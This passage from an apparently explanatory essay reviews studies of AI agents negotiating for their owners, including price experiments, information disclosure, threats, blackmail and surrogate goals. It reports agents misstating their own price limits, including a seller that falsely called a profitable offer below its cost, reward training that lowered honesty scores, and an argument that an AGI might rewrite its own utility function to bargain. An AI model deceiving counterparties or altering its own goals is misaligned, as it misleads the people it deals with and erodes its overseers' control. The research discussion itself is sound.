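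| GPT-5.2 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.56 |

Buyers and sellers both did better when the other side knew their limit, which is the opposite of what game theory predicts. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the uninformed side made ambitious demands and the informed side conceded towards them. The uninformed agents were slightly too trusting, but the informed agents' misleading claims about their own limits, described earlier, didn't get them better deals.

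An owner shouldn't expect this advantage to last, because training can teach an agent to use information about the other side's limit. The researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, by rewarding it for its share of the surplus. A buyer trained with access to the seller's limit moved the average price in its favour by about 0.45 of the surplus. Sellers trained with access to the buyer's limit moved it in their favour by 0.35 or 0.47, depending on the training method. With the second method, the average price exceeded the buyer's limit. On the judge's scale from 0 to 4, honesty scores fell by about 0.35 for trained buyers and by up to 0.72 for trained sellers.

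The experiment provides little evidence about whether reading prevents negotiations from failing, because almost none failed. A deal was always possible, and the models reached one in at least 97.5% of negotiations in every condition.

Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, made agreement harder. They tested ten models on 15 pairs of costs and values, with limits of two, four or six messages. They compared negotiations in which both agents knew only whether a profitable price existed ("coarse" information) with negotiations in which both knew the exact cost and value ("full" information). They also scored how evenly the agents divided the surplus, with 1 for an equal split and 0.19 for a split of 95% to 5%.

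Full information often led to more deals but less equal ones. With four messages, GPT-5.1 reached agreement in 70% of negotiations under coarse information and 93% under full information, but the average score of its agreements fell from 0.84 to 0.24. With six messages, full information raised Grok 4.7's agreement rate from 80% to 100% and lowered its score from 0.89 to 0.17. Seven of the ten models did better overall with full information in the six-message negotiations when failed talks counted as zero.

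As in the prize example, the side that made the offer gained most from the information. With a limit of two messages, one agent named a price and the other could only accept or reject it. Under full information, GPT-5.1 sellers got 97.3% of the surplus when they made the offer and 0.4% when the buyer did. Under coarse information, they got 68.8% and 27.4%. When only the seller had the exact figures, it did better than under coarse information in all ten models if it made the offer, but the same or worse in nine of them if the buyer did. An owner might therefore accept having its agent read if the agent made the final offer or had time to make counteroffers.

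Exact information was more useful when the surplus was small. Erdogan and colleagues also paired different models, and all six pairings did better with full information when the gap between cost and value was 15 or less. This fits Fearon's suggestion that private information does more harm when the range of acceptable deals is narrow. In one such negotiation without shared information, a seller with a cost of 22.4 rejected an offer of 25 and wrote that the offer was below its cost, although it had noted in its private reasoning that 25 would be profitable. The buyer's value was 26.6, so a deal was possible, but the talks failed. A buyer that could verify the seller's cost would have known the claim was false.

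Full information can also prevent deals. In auctions where three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price, both sides used the exact figures to demand more. As a result, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 64.1% of the possible gains, compared with 94.6% under coarse information, and Grok 4.7 achieved 62.1%, compared with 97.4%. In a separate test with four models trading goods, agents negotiating directly achieved more with coarse information. When a mediator proposed the trades, full information was better and brought the agents close to the maximum gains. This supports disclosing information to a secure box or mediator rather than to the counterpart.

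### Goals that others can see

An owner might also want its agent to be readable so that others believe the agent's threats. Miller and colleagues argue that an artificial general intelligence might rewrite its own utility function to bargain better, but that this would usually help only if others could at least partly observe the change. In their example, two agents must divide $100 and get nothing if they disagree. If one agent would visibly rather get nothing than less than $80, the other will probably let it have $80. If both agents have this preference, neither gets anything.

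The owner of an averse responder could do the same by building an agent that really minds fighting as little as a resolute one. A proposer that read the agent correctly would offer 0.4, and the owner would gain 0.3. But if the proposer's owner had built an agent that insisted on 0.7, the two agents would fight, and the responder's owner would expect only 0.1. Better reading could prevent the fight if one owner saw the other's agent before choosing its own. Clifton warns that agents may have to commit before they know what others have committed to, and that disclosure doesn't solve this problem.

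A readable agent may also be easier to threaten. Suppose an agent would pay either 10 or 40 to avoid some harm, each equally likely, and making a threat costs the blackmailer 25. A blackmailer that can't read the agent would collect 10 by demanding 10, or 20 on average by demanding 40, so neither threat is worth making. A blackmailer that can read the agent would threaten it only when it would pay 40, and make a profit of 15 each time.

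Miller and colleagues suggest that an agent could protect itself by visibly changing its goals so that it hated giving in to blackmail. Blackmailers who believed the change was real would probably leave it alone. But blackmail is hard to define. An opponent who insists on taking $80 out of $100 seems close to a blackmailer, but a barista who won't hand over a coffee until the customer pays is not one. An agent that treated every firm demand as blackmail would miss good deals.

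An owner could also give its agent what Clifton calls a surrogate goal, a harmless goal for others to threaten. The agent would respond to a threat to do something harmless, such as simulating clouds, just as it would to a threat against what its owner values. If a blackmailer made the harmless threat and carried it out, the owner would lose nothing it cared about. The blackmailer would first have to believe that the agent would respond to such a threat, and being readable could help the agent convince it.
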